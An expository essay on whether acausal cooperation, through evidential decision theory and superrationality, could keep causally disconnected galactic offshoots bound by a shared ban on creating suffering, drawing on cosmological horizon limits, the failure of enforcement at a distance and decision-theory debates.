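# Acausal cooperation among causally disconnected offshoots as a substitute for enforcing a ban on creating suffering

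## Offshoots that can never meet and a ban no one can enforce

Acausal cooperation means acting for another agent's benefit because of how one's decision relates to theirs, rather than because of anything the act causes them to do. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. It matters most for agents who cannot communicate, since agents who can talk, trade and retaliate have simpler ways to cooperate.

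A civilization that spreads from galaxy to galaxy would eventually contain a great many agents of that kind. An *offshoot* is a self-governing settlement descended from a common founding civilization. Suppose the founders agree, before anyone leaves, on a rule against torture and against deliberately creating minds that suffer. Every offshoot takes this rule, *the ban*, with it. Two offshoots are *causally disconnected* when no signal or object that either sends from now on can ever reach the other. They share a past, and perhaps a way of thinking, but they can no longer affect each other. Could the ban survive among such offshoots, even though none can enforce it on another?

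### Why light cannot reach everything

In a universe like ours, a signal can't reach every place, however long one waits. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) compares galaxies to marks on a rubber band. As the band stretches, the marks move apart, and the ones farthest from each other separate fastest. Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together despite this expansion. The Milky Way belongs to one of them, the Local Group, with 54 other galaxies. Everything outside the Local Group is receding from it.

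A light signal sent towards a receding galaxy therefore has to cross a gap that widens during the journey. Because the expansion is speeding up, light can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which cosmologists call the event horizon. If the expansion were slowing down, the light would always arrive eventually. For a signal leaving Earth today, the event horizon is about 16.5 billion light-years away. (Distances here are "comoving", which means they exclude any expansion after today, so a galaxy's distance stays roughly the same over time.) Ord calls the region inside the horizon the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

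The horizon works in both directions. If nothing sent from here today can reach a galaxy, then nothing that happens there today can ever have an effect here. We can still see galaxies far beyond the horizon, out to some 46 billion light-years, because the light we see set out when the gap was smaller. Someone who watched such a galaxy for ever would see events there unfold more and more slowly, and grow dimmer and redder, as they approached a certain date without ever reaching it. Whatever its inhabitants did after that date would stay unknown here.

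The affectable universe is also shrinking. By Ord's figures, it loses about three galaxies every year, which amounts to only 1% of its volume in 50 million years. After about 150 billion years, no signal will be able to cross from the Local Group to even the nearest neighboring group, and other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Ord calls what follows the era of isolation, and he expects it to be the period in which most computation could happen and most lives could be lived. Offshoots in different galaxy groups would therefore be causally disconnected for most of history.

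### How many settlements can still signal home

Many settlements would not have to wait 150 billion years. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) asks how much of a spreading civilization could send a message back to the galaxy where it began. He models settlement as a sphere growing at a constant speed *v*, written as a fraction of the speed of light, with no rival civilization in the way.

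His method is a kind of bookkeeping. Light leaving home now can cover 16.6 billion light-years in all of future time (he uses slightly different measurements from Ord's), and Olson treats this as a budget. A ship travelling at speed *v* to a galaxy at distance *R* uses up *R/v* of the budget, because that is how far light would have gone in the meantime. Each message between the new settlement and home uses up another *R*. So the two can exchange *n* successive messages only if

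$$\frac{R}{v} + nR \le 16.6 \text{ billion light-years.}$$

Take ships at half the speed of light. With *n* = 0, no messages at all, the furthest galaxy they ever reach is 8.3 billion light-years away. With *n* = 1, a single message home, the limit is about 5.5 billion. The second radius is two-thirds of the first, and volume goes with the cube of the radius, so only about 30% of the civilization's final volume can ever report back. The other 70% can't. In general the share that can still signal home is

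$$\frac{1}{(1+v)^3}.$$

At 26% of light speed, this fraction is one half. It falls to one eighth as the speed approaches that of light, so seven eighths of the civilization's final volume can never send a signal home. Expanding faster brings in more galaxies, but a larger fraction of them are already too far away to signal home when the civilization reaches them.

The same bookkeeping with *n* = 2 gives the settlements that can send a message home and still receive the reply. That splits the final volume into regions of slow contact, one-way contact and no contact:

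| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | Slow contact: a reply from home can arrive | One-way contact: a message home, but no reply | No contact: no message home, ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 28.5% | 21.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 17.1% | 70.4% |
| close to 1 | 3.7% | 8.8% | 87.5% |

These shares apply on the day each settlement is founded and get worse afterwards because the horizon keeps closing in. A settlement in the last column may keep receiving messages that home sent long before, but it can never answer them, and nothing home sends after the founding will arrive.

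Olson's formula concerns messages home, but the ban also has to hold between offshoots. The same budget applies to messages between them. Two settlements at the same distance on opposite sides of home are 2*R* apart, so one message between them uses as much of the budget as a message home plus the reply. Such a pair is disconnected from the start unless both lie in the slow-contact region, which at half the speed of light is an eighth of the whole. But neighboring settlements can talk for billions of years, however far both are from home.

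The expansion of the universe limits how many messages the Local Group can exchange with galaxies outside it, but not how many can pass within it. Olson estimates that an exchange with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group at about 6 million light-years, could include roughly 2,770 successive messages before the end of time, half of them replies. The number falls to about 1,510 for the IC 342 group, at 11 million light-years, and around 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million. A message to NGC 300 takes at least 6 million years, and later ones take much longer as the distance grows.

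It isn't obvious that anyone would settle the no-contact region. Olson points out that a civilization with purely local aims would gain nothing from doing so, because nothing useful could ever come back. He thinks expansion would still continue if the settlers of each new galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next one, and that this process would be robust to drifting values. That is a problem for the ban, because the outermost offshoots would come from a very long chain of settlements that could continue even if none of them kept the founders' values.

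### What changing dark energy would alter

Ord and Olson both assume the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM. In this model, the acceleration comes from dark energy, an unexplained component of the universe whose density stays constant as space expands. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has cast some doubt on whether that density is constant.

Whether offshoots can ever meet depends on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. ΛCDM sets it at exactly –1, and Ord works out what other values would mean. If *w* is between –1 and –1/3, the expansion still accelerates for ever and only a finite number of galaxies are ever reachable, so the situation is roughly the same as at –1. If *w* is above –1/3, there is no horizon, and light can eventually reach any number of galaxies. If *w* is below –1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, so no offshoot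 survives in the long term.

The doubts come mainly from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps the positions of tens of millions of galaxies. Berkeley Lab (2025), which manages the project, announced hints in March 2025 that dark energy is changing over time. DESI's data alone still fitted ΛCDM, but the hints appear when researchers combine the map with other observations. *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) gives the departure from ΛCDM as 3.1 standard deviations when the map is combined with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. In a newer analysis by the DESI collaboration, *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure of 2.7, or 3.2 with exploding stars added.

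There are reasons to be cautious about the evidence that dark energy is changing. *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives $w_0w_a$ Tension* (2026) traces the preference for changing dark energy largely to one of DESI's data points and finds that exploding stars on their own add little. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025) attributes it instead to a particular catalogue of exploding stars. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) reduces the evidence to below two standard deviations by changing an assumption about how much the early universe scattered light. On the other side, *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) compares two separate surveys of how gravity bends the light of galaxies. Both favor changing dark energy once combined with other data, but the results are not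 fully independent because both combinations include exploding stars. Senior cosmologists disagree in public. In *Dark energy could be fading*, the science writer Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" and George Efstathiou as confident that the DESI team has misread its result. DESI has finished its map, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*, but the collaboration has yet to analyze the full dataset.

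If the hints are right and acceleration weakens but never stops, the budget of 16.6 billion light-years would grow, and so would the number of messages to NGC 300. Olson's percentages would stay the same, because the budget cancels out of them. The share that can signal home depends only on *v*, so the share that can't would still be seven-eighths.

The horizon disappears only if the acceleration stops for good, which could happen. Most analyses describe dark energy with the formula *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 – *a*), where *a* is the scale of the universe relative to today, and the DESI combinations favor a negative *w*ₐ. If the formula continues to hold, *w* keeps rising as the universe grows, and dark energy fades away. *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) accordingly projects that matter will dominate the distant future. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas,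 Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) goes further with one specific model of dark energy, and finds a 93.8% preference for a future that may end in collapse. But the formula is a convenient fit to light from the past, and no observation tests it for *a* above 1. These futures are extrapolations, and it would be rash to plan on them or on ΛCDM.

If the horizon did disappear, pairs of offshoots that ΛCDM separates permanently could make contact, but only after an immense delay. In a collapsing universe, some pairs would still never make contact because time would run out first. An immense delay would hinder enforcement of a ban nearly as much as permanent separation.

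### Why punishment from afar fails

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay by the research group Forethought on how to govern a settled galaxy and beyond, argues that any system that depends on observing and punishing wrongdoing across millions of light-years is doomed. One example is an offshoot in NGC 300 that breaks the ban by running millions of tormented minds on its computers.

Enforcing the ban requires someone to notice a violation. Evidence of one takes 6 million years to reach the Milky Way, and there may be no visible evidence at all. Forethought raises this problem for honest trade between galaxies. A partner in Andromeda could promise to run one kind of mind on its computers and then run another, and the two would plausibly look much the same from space. Minds in torment would presumably be no easier to tell from minds at peace, and an offshoot that created them could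 try to hide them.

Someone must then send an expedition. This would take a lot of resources, and the inhabitants of each neighboring galaxy would rather strengthen their own defenses and let someone else go. An expedition traveling at half the speed of light needs another 12 million years, so it arrives at least 18 million years after the crime, and its opponent has had all that time to prepare. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, which Forethought treats as a real possibility, the expedition loses.

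Olson's bookkeeping shows that an expedition from home could reach few settlements. In the most favorable case, the settlement breaks the ban on the day it is founded and home reacts as soon as it hears. The original ships use *R/v* of the budget, the news uses *R*, and the expedition uses *R/v* again. The expedition can then reach 1/(2 + *v*)³ of the final volume. That is about 9% at 26% of light speed, 6% at half, and 4% near light speed, and it can never exceed one eighth. Nearby offshoots could reach more places than home could, but they are the same neighbors who would prefer not to get involved.

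The remaining option is deterrence, the hope that the prospect of punishment will keep offshoots from breaking the ban. A threat deters a calculating offender only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, exceeds the gain from the crime. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone recognizes the violation, a one-in-five chance that somebody then funds an expedition, and a one-in-ten chance that the expedition wins. These numbers are invented and probably too high. The chance of punishment is then 0.002, so deterring a crime worth 10 units to the offender would take a penalty of more than 5,000 units. The penalty would also fall on whoever happens to govern the place 18 million years later.

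The same delay weakens milder sanctions. Tit-for-tat, where each side cooperates for as long as the other does, works among people because a cheat soon loses the other side's cooperation. In Forethought's example, a trader on Earth learns after 2 million years that the partner in Andromeda has cheated from the beginning. The trader can then stop cooperating, but the partner has already benefited for 2 million years.

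This argument is weaker over short distances. News takes only years to travel between neighboring stars, so something like ordinary deterrence might work there. But causally disconnected offshoots have no chance of punishing each other, so no penalty is large enough to deter them.

Punishment, even when it is possible, also comes too late for the minds that have already suffered. Forethought lists astronomical suffering among the harms that a single rogue star system could do while everyone else looked on. It considers it statistically inevitable that some system, among billions of slowly diverging galaxies, will go wrong in a way like this. It proposes sending a local enforcer with every probe instead of relying on distant justice.

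### The dilemma that remains

Without punishment, the offshoots are in a situation much like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Let there be two disconnected offshoots, A and B. Both dislike suffering wherever it happens, including where they will never see it, and each counts a violation of the ban anywhere as a loss of 3. Each could also get something worth 4 to it by breaking the ban at home, cheap labor perhaps. Breaking the ban thus brings an offshoot a net gain of 1 and costs the other one 3:

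| | B keeps the ban | B breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: –3, B: +1 |
| **A breaks the ban** | A: +1, B: –3 | A: –2, B: –2 |

The payoffs measure how good each offshoot considers the outcome, not what it will experience or find out. For example, A never learns which column it is in.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing A does can affect B, so A should treat B's choice as fixed, even if A is uncertain what it is. If B keeps the ban, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. If B breaks the ban, A gets –2 by breaking it too and –3 by keeping it. Breaking the ban is therefore better for A by 1 whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both break the ban and get –2, when both would have got 0 by keeping it.

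According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news. An act can be good news about things it does not cause. Suppose A thinks that B, which has the same founders and similar habits of thought, is 90% likely to make the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. If A learns that it will keep the ban, it should then be 90% confident that B will keep it too. The expected value of keeping the ban is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (–3) = –0.3. The expected value of breaking it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (–2) = –1.7, so A should keep the ban under EDT.

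So the two theories lead to opposite choices from the same table. A defender of CDT will object that A is confusing good news with good results, because A's choice has no effect on what B does. The argument from correlated choice depends on whether the 90% is believable and, if it is, whether A should act on it.

People in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas seldom need to settle any of this, because they can change the payoffs until cooperating is in each player's interest. They sign contracts, deal with each other repeatedly, guard their reputations or threaten reprisals. All of these methods require something to pass between the players, even if only a rumor, and nothing passes between causally disconnected offshoots. What reason does an offshoot then have to keep the ban, if the others can never find out whether it did?

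## Which offshoots need a further reason to keep the ban

The simplest reason for an offshoot to keep the ban is that its people still hate suffering. If a torture chamber in their own galaxy would appall them, they won't build one, and they don't need a theory about distant offshoots to stop them. Thousands of offshoots could keep the ban out of conviction, and they would seem to be honoring a treaty even though each was only doing what it already wanted to do.

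An offshoot might also keep the ban because it can't break it. The founders could build a restraint into the minds or machines they send out, roughly like Forethought's local enforcer. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines a brand that compels anyone who wears it to cooperate with every other wearer. An agent who looked only at causal effects would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor of all the agents, as the founders would be, would want every one of them to have it. The founders' descendants may disagree, however. Armstrong assumes that agents can bind their future selves, for instance by rewiring their own motives, except when a future self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. After a few million years, both could easily be true of an offshoot. An inherited restraint therefore has to be one that the offshoot can't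 remove even if it wants to.

Acausal cooperation applies to an offshoot that could break the ban and would profit from it, but refrains because of what refraining implies about the other offshoots. It might lead only some kinds of offshoot to keep the ban once their values have drifted and they have lost their conviction, or once somebody has worked out how to remove a built-in restraint.

### What a tempted offshoot must want

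Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that civilizations with no causal contact can cooperate if they care about what happens in each other's regions. Oesterheld sets out five conditions. A cooperator must care about the state of the world, and not only about its own acts or feelings. It must care about places where other cooperators may live. The others must be able to work out what it wants, and they must be able to provide some of it. The exchange must also leave everyone better off than if each had pursued only its own goals.

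An offshoot can accept the ban without meeting the condition about caring for the state of the world. It could treat the ban purely as a rule against torturing anyone itself, and would then have no stake in whether others did. Oesterheld doubts that many people's morals are limited to their own conduct in this way, since those who refuse to kill or lie usually also dislike it when others do.

The condition about mutual gain can fail even when both sides care about distant places. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a queen wants only paperclips and a king in another universe wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. Every ton the queen makes into staples for the king is a ton she can't make into paperclips, so a trade can't leave them both better off.

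An example in Treutlein (2023), *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows how an exchange can benefit both sides. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and both care about how the other's units are spent. Each unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns on each person's spending, so *x* units from either person are worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If Alice instead spends one unit on Bob's goals and Bob spends two on hers, Alice gets 9 + 2 = 11 and Bob gets √2 + √6, or about 3.86. Bob gains because the one unit from Alice is worth more to him than the last two he would have spent on himself.

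### The word "here"

These exchanges rely on what Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* calls *universe-wide values*. (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, means compromising with the values of distant, similar reasoners because doing so is evidence that they compromise too.) Someone has universe-wide values if a large enough impact outside the region they can causally affect would dominate their choices. *Local values* are preferences only about one's own region. An offshoot can have some of each.

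The two offshoots in the earlier dilemma, A and B, had both kinds, and exactly the same ones, yet they were in conflict. Identical agents can be opponents if their preferences are *indexical*, meaning that they contain words like "my" or "here", which refer to different things depending on who holds the preference. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". Their beliefs match word for word, but if they live in different countries, they want different things.

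A and B both valued cheap labor *here* at 4 and a violation *anywhere* at −3. If each instead valued cheap labor wherever it occurs, every violation would be worth 4 − 3 = 1 to both of them, and both would want the ban broken everywhere. If the labor were worth only 2, every violation would be worth −1 to both, and neither would break the ban. There is no dilemma in either case. Treutlein gets the same result in a model where preferences don't distinguish one universe from another. In that model, agents who are certain that all the others share their type have nothing to trade.

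A moral theory can also be implicitly limited to what an agent can affect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers agents who ignore everyone they cannot causally affect. Two such agents can accept the same theory and have the same perfect information, yet still end up with an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have had. Similarly, an offshoot whose people opposed suffering "wherever we can do something about it" would give no weight to violations beyond its reach, even though its people might sound like universal moralists.

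### Four offshoots

Consider four offshoots, each of which could get something worth 4 to it by breaking the ban at home.

The *abolitionist* opposes suffering everywhere and counts any violation as a loss of 10. The *profiteer* has the same values as A and B. It minds suffering elsewhere but gains overall by causing it at home. The *archivist* is indifferent to suffering but wants the founders' library preserved in as many regions as possible. It values each distant copy at 6, and the host loses 1 by keeping one. The *homebody* cares only about what happens in its own region and doesn't mind suffering there.

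Assume, as Treutlein does for many of his results, that an offshoot's total utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each offshoot's conduct:

$$u_i = \sum_j u_{i,j}(a_j).$$

Here *a*ⱼ is what offshoot *j* does, and *u*ᵢ,ⱼ is how much offshoot *i* values it. The table gives these contributions. (The assumption excludes anyone who cares about, say, the average happiness of the whole universe.)

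| Offshoot | Net gain from breaking the ban at home | Value to it of another offshoot keeping the ban | Value to it of a library elsewhere | What could repay it for keeping the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionist | 4 – 10 = –6 | 10 | 0 | Needs no repayment |
| Profiteer | 4 – 3 = +1 | 3 | 0 | Others keeping the ban |
| Archivist | 4 – 0 = +4 | 0 | 6 | Libraries elsewhere |
| Homebody | 4 – 0 = +4 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

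The abolitionist offshoot keeps the ban without a further reason. It would sacrifice a lot to have other offshoots keep it too, but its own restraint is weak evidence of what a tempted offshoot will do, because it gives up nothing by refraining.

The exchange is most straightforward between two profiteers. Each wants the same thing from the other, so each can tell what the other wants from its own preferences.

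If every offshoot kept the ban, including the archivist, the archivist would gain nothing and lose 4. A universe of archivists might fill up with libraries, but all of them would break the ban. An archivist needs others to keep libraries in return for keeping it. Suppose an abolitionist keeps a library and the archivist keeps the ban. The archivist gets 6 – 4 = 2 and the abolitionist gets 10 – 1 = 9, so both are better off. If a distant library were worth only 3 to the archivist, it would lose 1 by agreeing, and would need another library or two in return. How such terms could be settled without any negotiation is a problem in itself.

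A profiteer could make the same trade for a net gain of 2. But the archivist doesn't care how the profiteer treats minds in its own region, so the trade gives the profiteer no reason to keep the ban there and protects only the minds in the archivist's region.

Trades with archivists are also less plausible. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that this kind of cooperation matters to an agent only if some agents who decide as she does have different values and she can find out what those values are. The other offshoots can't ask archivists what they value. A shared history would help them guess, but the further an offshoot has drifted, the less its founders' records reveal about it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also suggests that agents' decisions may be much more closely correlated with those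 of agents who share their values. If so, a profiteer's choice is better evidence of what other profiteers will choose than of what archivists will.

Acausal trade with the homebody is impossible. Its *u*ᵢ,ⱼ is zero for every offshoot other than itself, so nothing that happens elsewhere can make up for the 4 it would lose. Oesterheld's version is the Namuhs, an imaginary species who care only about other Namuhs and could not exist under our laws of physics. We can't trade with them, even though they are excellent decision theorists, because we have no way to help them. A homebody's neighbors can still pay or threaten it until it is causally disconnected from everyone else.

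This reasoning does not support the ban itself. Oesterheld imagines twenty pure sadists who think alike and play a game in which the payoff is hours spent torturing a slave. Suppose each can either take 5 hours or give 2 hours to each of the other nineteen. They get 5 hours each if they all take and 38 each if they all give. Sadists who understood acausal cooperation would give, increasing the amount of torture more than sevenfold. As Oesterheld argues, a decision theory is a way for agents to pursue their goals, whatever those are. Offshoots that came to value suffering for its own sake could use the same argument to produce more of it.

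### Would offshoots still care about places they can never see?

Everything so far depends on how many offshoots are profiteers or archivists and how many have become homebodies. No one has evidence about societies that have been apart for a billion years, so the arguments rely on human psychology and guesses about selection.

Human behavior gives some reason to doubt that offshoots would care about distant strangers. As Oesterheld notes, most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and prefer local causes even when help abroad would achieve more. They do this even though they share a planet with the people they neglect. Selection might make concern for strangers rarer still. Olson's chain of settlement doesn't depend on shared values, so offshoots that care only about what happens nearby could spread as well as any others.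 And if breaking the ban makes an offshoot richer than its neighbors, those that refrain for the sake of strangers may be outcompeted. Finnveden adds that AI systems might not have universe-wide values by default, which matters if machines end up governing some of the offshoots.

But distance also changes what people care about. Oesterheld draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. He reports experiments by Bain and colleagues, who asked people to picture society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalization of marijuana. Participants reliably supported the change if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered much less. This is close to the concern the ban needs, but Oesterheld treats the findings as tentative, and the participants were imagining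 their own society a few decades ahead, not strangers in an unreachable galaxy.

There is also a moral argument. A commenter on *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the forum copy of Finnveden's essay, quotes the claim, from an introduction to the subject, that suffering is bad for someone wherever it happens, even in worlds from which no information can ever reach us. People who still accept the reasons for the ban would find it hard to explain why those reasons don't apply beyond a horizon. Finnveden suggests that concern about suffering may be more widespread in the universe than any particular vision of a good future. A future is good only if many complicated things go right, whereas suffering is enough to make it bad. If so, opposition to suffering may be among the last of the founders' values that offshoots abandon.

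Purely local values may also be less stable than they look. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because even a selfish agent has to value some future version of itself, and there are several ways to decide which versions count. Similarly, a homebody that founds new settlements has to decide whether they are still part of "us". If it decides they are, it will care about places that later pass beyond its reach.

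The evidence seems to favor mixed values. Finnveden thinks most people already have values that are partly universe-wide, and that this part has to be traded off against the rest. An offshoot might likewise keep some concern for distant suffering as one weak motive among stronger ones.

A weak motive could be enough. Let *s* be the loss that an offshoot assigns to each violation, at home or elsewhere, and let breaking the ban at home still bring in 4. The offshoot is tempted whenever *s* is less than 4. Suppose there are *n* offshoots like it and, for the moment, that they all choose alike. If all of them break the ban, each gets 4 – *ns*. If all keep it, each gets 0. So they are tempted, but would still prefer that everyone kept the ban, whenever

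$$\frac{4}{n} < s < 4.$$

With two offshoots, *s* has to be between 2 and 4. With a thousand, *s* only has to be above 0.004, so an offshoot's aversion to suffering could fall from 10 to 0.01 and the offshoot could still gain from cooperation.

This works only if an offshoot's concern keeps adding up as the number of regions grows. If all distant suffering could never count for more than, say, 0.4 in an offshoot's deliberations, a thousand offshoots would be no better than a handful. Human concern may well have such a ceiling. Finnveden, who takes these arguments more seriously than most, says that learning how large the far future might be has probably already made him about as altruistic as abstract knowledge of high stakes ever will.

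## Treating one's own choice as evidence about another offshoot's

The calculation with a thousand offshoots assumed that they all choose alike. No offshoot can check this across a horizon, but each one learns its own choice, and if the others think as it does, that choice is evidence about theirs.

### The twin's argument

In a *twin prisoner's dilemma*, the two players think alike and know that they do. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, makes a case for cooperating that he first published as a magazine column in June 1983. For two offshoots, A and B, it goes like this:

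1. A and B face the same choice with the same payoffs, and both know it.
2. Each will settle the choice by reasoning, and they reason alike.
3. So they will choose alike. Either both keep the ban or both break it.
4. Each would rather that both kept it than that both broke it.
5. If those are the only two possible outcomes, each should make the choice that belongs to the better one.

Each should therefore keep the ban. Two profiteers, which gain by causing suffering at home but mind it elsewhere, satisfy steps 1 and 4 if they have the same payoffs and know it. Hofstadter supports step 3 with an example from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither has influenced the other. If reasoning can settle whether to cooperate, he argues, everyone who reasons well must reach the same answer. He calls a group of reasoners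 *superrational* if they are all rational, all rely on each other to be rational, all rely on each other to rely on this, and so on.

Perfect rationality is a strong assumption to make about an offshoot. Oesterheld prefers to assume that agents decide in similar ways, which is closer to what offshoots would inherit from their founders. Similar agents don't even need to reason well. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, remarks that two prisoners might be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

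Oesterheld explains why A can't do better by following the rule "every offshoot keeps the ban except A". A has selfish reasons to exempt itself, but they give B no reason to exempt A. B has its own selfish reasons to exempt B. So if A's reasoning is evidence of anything, it is evidence that every offshoot exempts itself.

Lewis showed that each player in a prisoner's dilemma also faces Newcomb's problem, in which a player gets an opaque box and can also take $1,000 from a transparent one. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is usually right and has already acted. Lewis replaces the predictor with a second prisoner, so that each gets the million only if the other leaves the thousand. One way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch, and another person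 in the same position is a rough replica. For A, the profit from breaking the ban is like the thousand, and B's restraint is like the million.

### How much correlation is enough

The replica doesn't have to be a good one. Let keeping the ban cost A an amount *c*, and let B's keeping it be worth *b* to A. Suppose A thinks B will keep the ban with probability *p* if A keeps it, and with probability *q* if A breaks it. Taking the case where both break it as zero, evidential decision theory values A's two options at

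$$V(\text{keep}) = pb - c, \qquad V(\text{break}) = qb.$$

Keeping the ban is better news when

$$(p - q)\,b > c.$$

The *decision correlation*, *p* – *q*, is how much more likely B is to keep the ban given that A keeps it than given that A doesn't. In the earlier dilemma, the probabilities were 90% and 10%, *b* was 3 and *c* was 1. The correlation was therefore 0.8, so (*p* – *q*)*b* was 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is more than *c*.

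Suppose that each offshoot counts a violation anywhere as a loss of 10 and could get something worth 11 by committing one at home. Then *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, so any correlation above 0.1 is enough to favor keeping the ban. If A thinks B is 60% likely to keep the ban when A does and 40% likely when A doesn't, keeping it is worth 6 – 1 = 5 and breaking it is worth 4. At 55% and 45%, keeping and breaking it are worth the same. Lewis states the same condition in terms of how reliably the replica matches the player, averaged over the two choices. This average must exceed (1 + *c*/*b*)/2, which is 55% here. With his boxes of $1,000 and $1 million, it must exceed only 50.05%.

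B's general trustworthiness doesn't affect A's decision. Suppose A is 97% sure that B will keep the ban if A does, and 92% sure if A doesn't. B is very likely to keep the ban either way, but the correlation is only 0.05, so EDT favors breaking it. If the figures were 15% and 3%, B would probably break the ban whatever A did, but the correlation would be 0.12, so EDT would favor keeping it.

With many offshoots, A adds up its correlation *r*ⱼ with each of the others:

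$$b\sum_j r_j > c.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 other offshoots. A's choice is no evidence about 9,900 of them, and its correlation with the choice of each of the remaining 100 is 0.01. These correlations sum to 1, so A should expect one more of the others to keep the ban if A keeps it than if A doesn't. A values that offshoot's restraint at 10 and gives up 1 by keeping the ban. The other 9,900 benefit from A's restraint and offer nothing in return, but this doesn't change the calculation. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) makes a similar point about problems where one person's contribution often changes nothing, arguing that EDT can require people to do their part when causal decision theory does not.

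Some correlations could be negative, if certain offshoots tended to do the opposite of what A does. Oesterheld thinks such agents would be rare, and he shows that negative correlations can't predominate on average. This is because if B does the opposite of A, and C does the opposite of B, then C does the same as A. He works with covariance, a related measure. For a choice between two acts, the average covariance between pairs of 1,001 agents could be as high as 0.25 but no lower than –0.00025. This average doesn't rule out that A in particular tends to do the opposite of most other agents.

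Large numbers also make the argument fragile. With a billion offshoots and *b* = 10, the break-even average correlation is one in ten billion. Nobody could distinguish that from zero, so A would be basing its conduct on a guess about the tenth decimal place. The sum is also valid only if each violation matters separately. If A cared only whether the universe was *entirely* free of torture, and a thousand other offshoots each kept the ban with an independent probability of 99%, the chance that all of them kept it would be less than 1 in 20,000. A's restraint would almost certainly achieve nothing that A valued.

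### The causal objection

Lewis accepted that two prisoners might be certain to decide alike, but still thought each should defect. He rejected step 5. As in the earlier dilemma, A's choice can't affect B's, so breaking the ban leaves A better off by 1 whatever B does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about.

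This is the dominance argument, and everyone agrees that it sometimes fails. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed, when studying makes passing more likely. Causal decision theorists think dominance arguments are unsafe only when the act can influence the outcome in this way, while evidentialists think they are just as unsafe when the act is evidence about the outcome.

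Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, defends the broader view with a story about a universe made of two mirror-image halves. A traveler discovers that what looks like his reflection is a double who does everything he does. If the traveler kills a bird with a stone, a second bird dies in the other half. He didn't cause the second death, but Leslie says he ensured it, and calls this relation "quasi-causation". By the same reasoning, if an offshoot with an exact double builds a torture chamber, it ensures that its double builds one too. The offshoot gains 1 from its own chamber and loses 10 from its double's.

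Leslie then replaces the double with an actor who tries to copy the player's every move. The actor is responding to what he sees, so this is ordinary causation, and the player should plainly cooperate. But there is a small chance that the actor will slip, so anyone who draws the usual four-cell table can still be tempted to argue that defecting is better whether or not the actor cooperates. So we can't tell from the table alone whether a dominance argument is sound.

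The main question is what B would have done if A had chosen differently. Leslie can insist that his double *would* have thrown a stone if he had, because the universe is symmetrical. No law of symmetry connects two offshoots that are merely similar. If somebody in A had changed a deciding vote on a whim, it seems natural to say that B would have carried on as before.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* addresses the related objection that A's choice changes only A's beliefs about B, not what B does. ("MSR" is Oesterheld's idea of superrational cooperation across a multiverse.) It replies that one could say the same about flipping a light switch. In a universe that follows laws, nothing happens that wasn't going to happen, so people can only act in the way that makes their goals most likely given what they know. This doesn't settle the matter, because a causal decision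 theorist can answer that the light would have stayed off if nobody had touched the switch.

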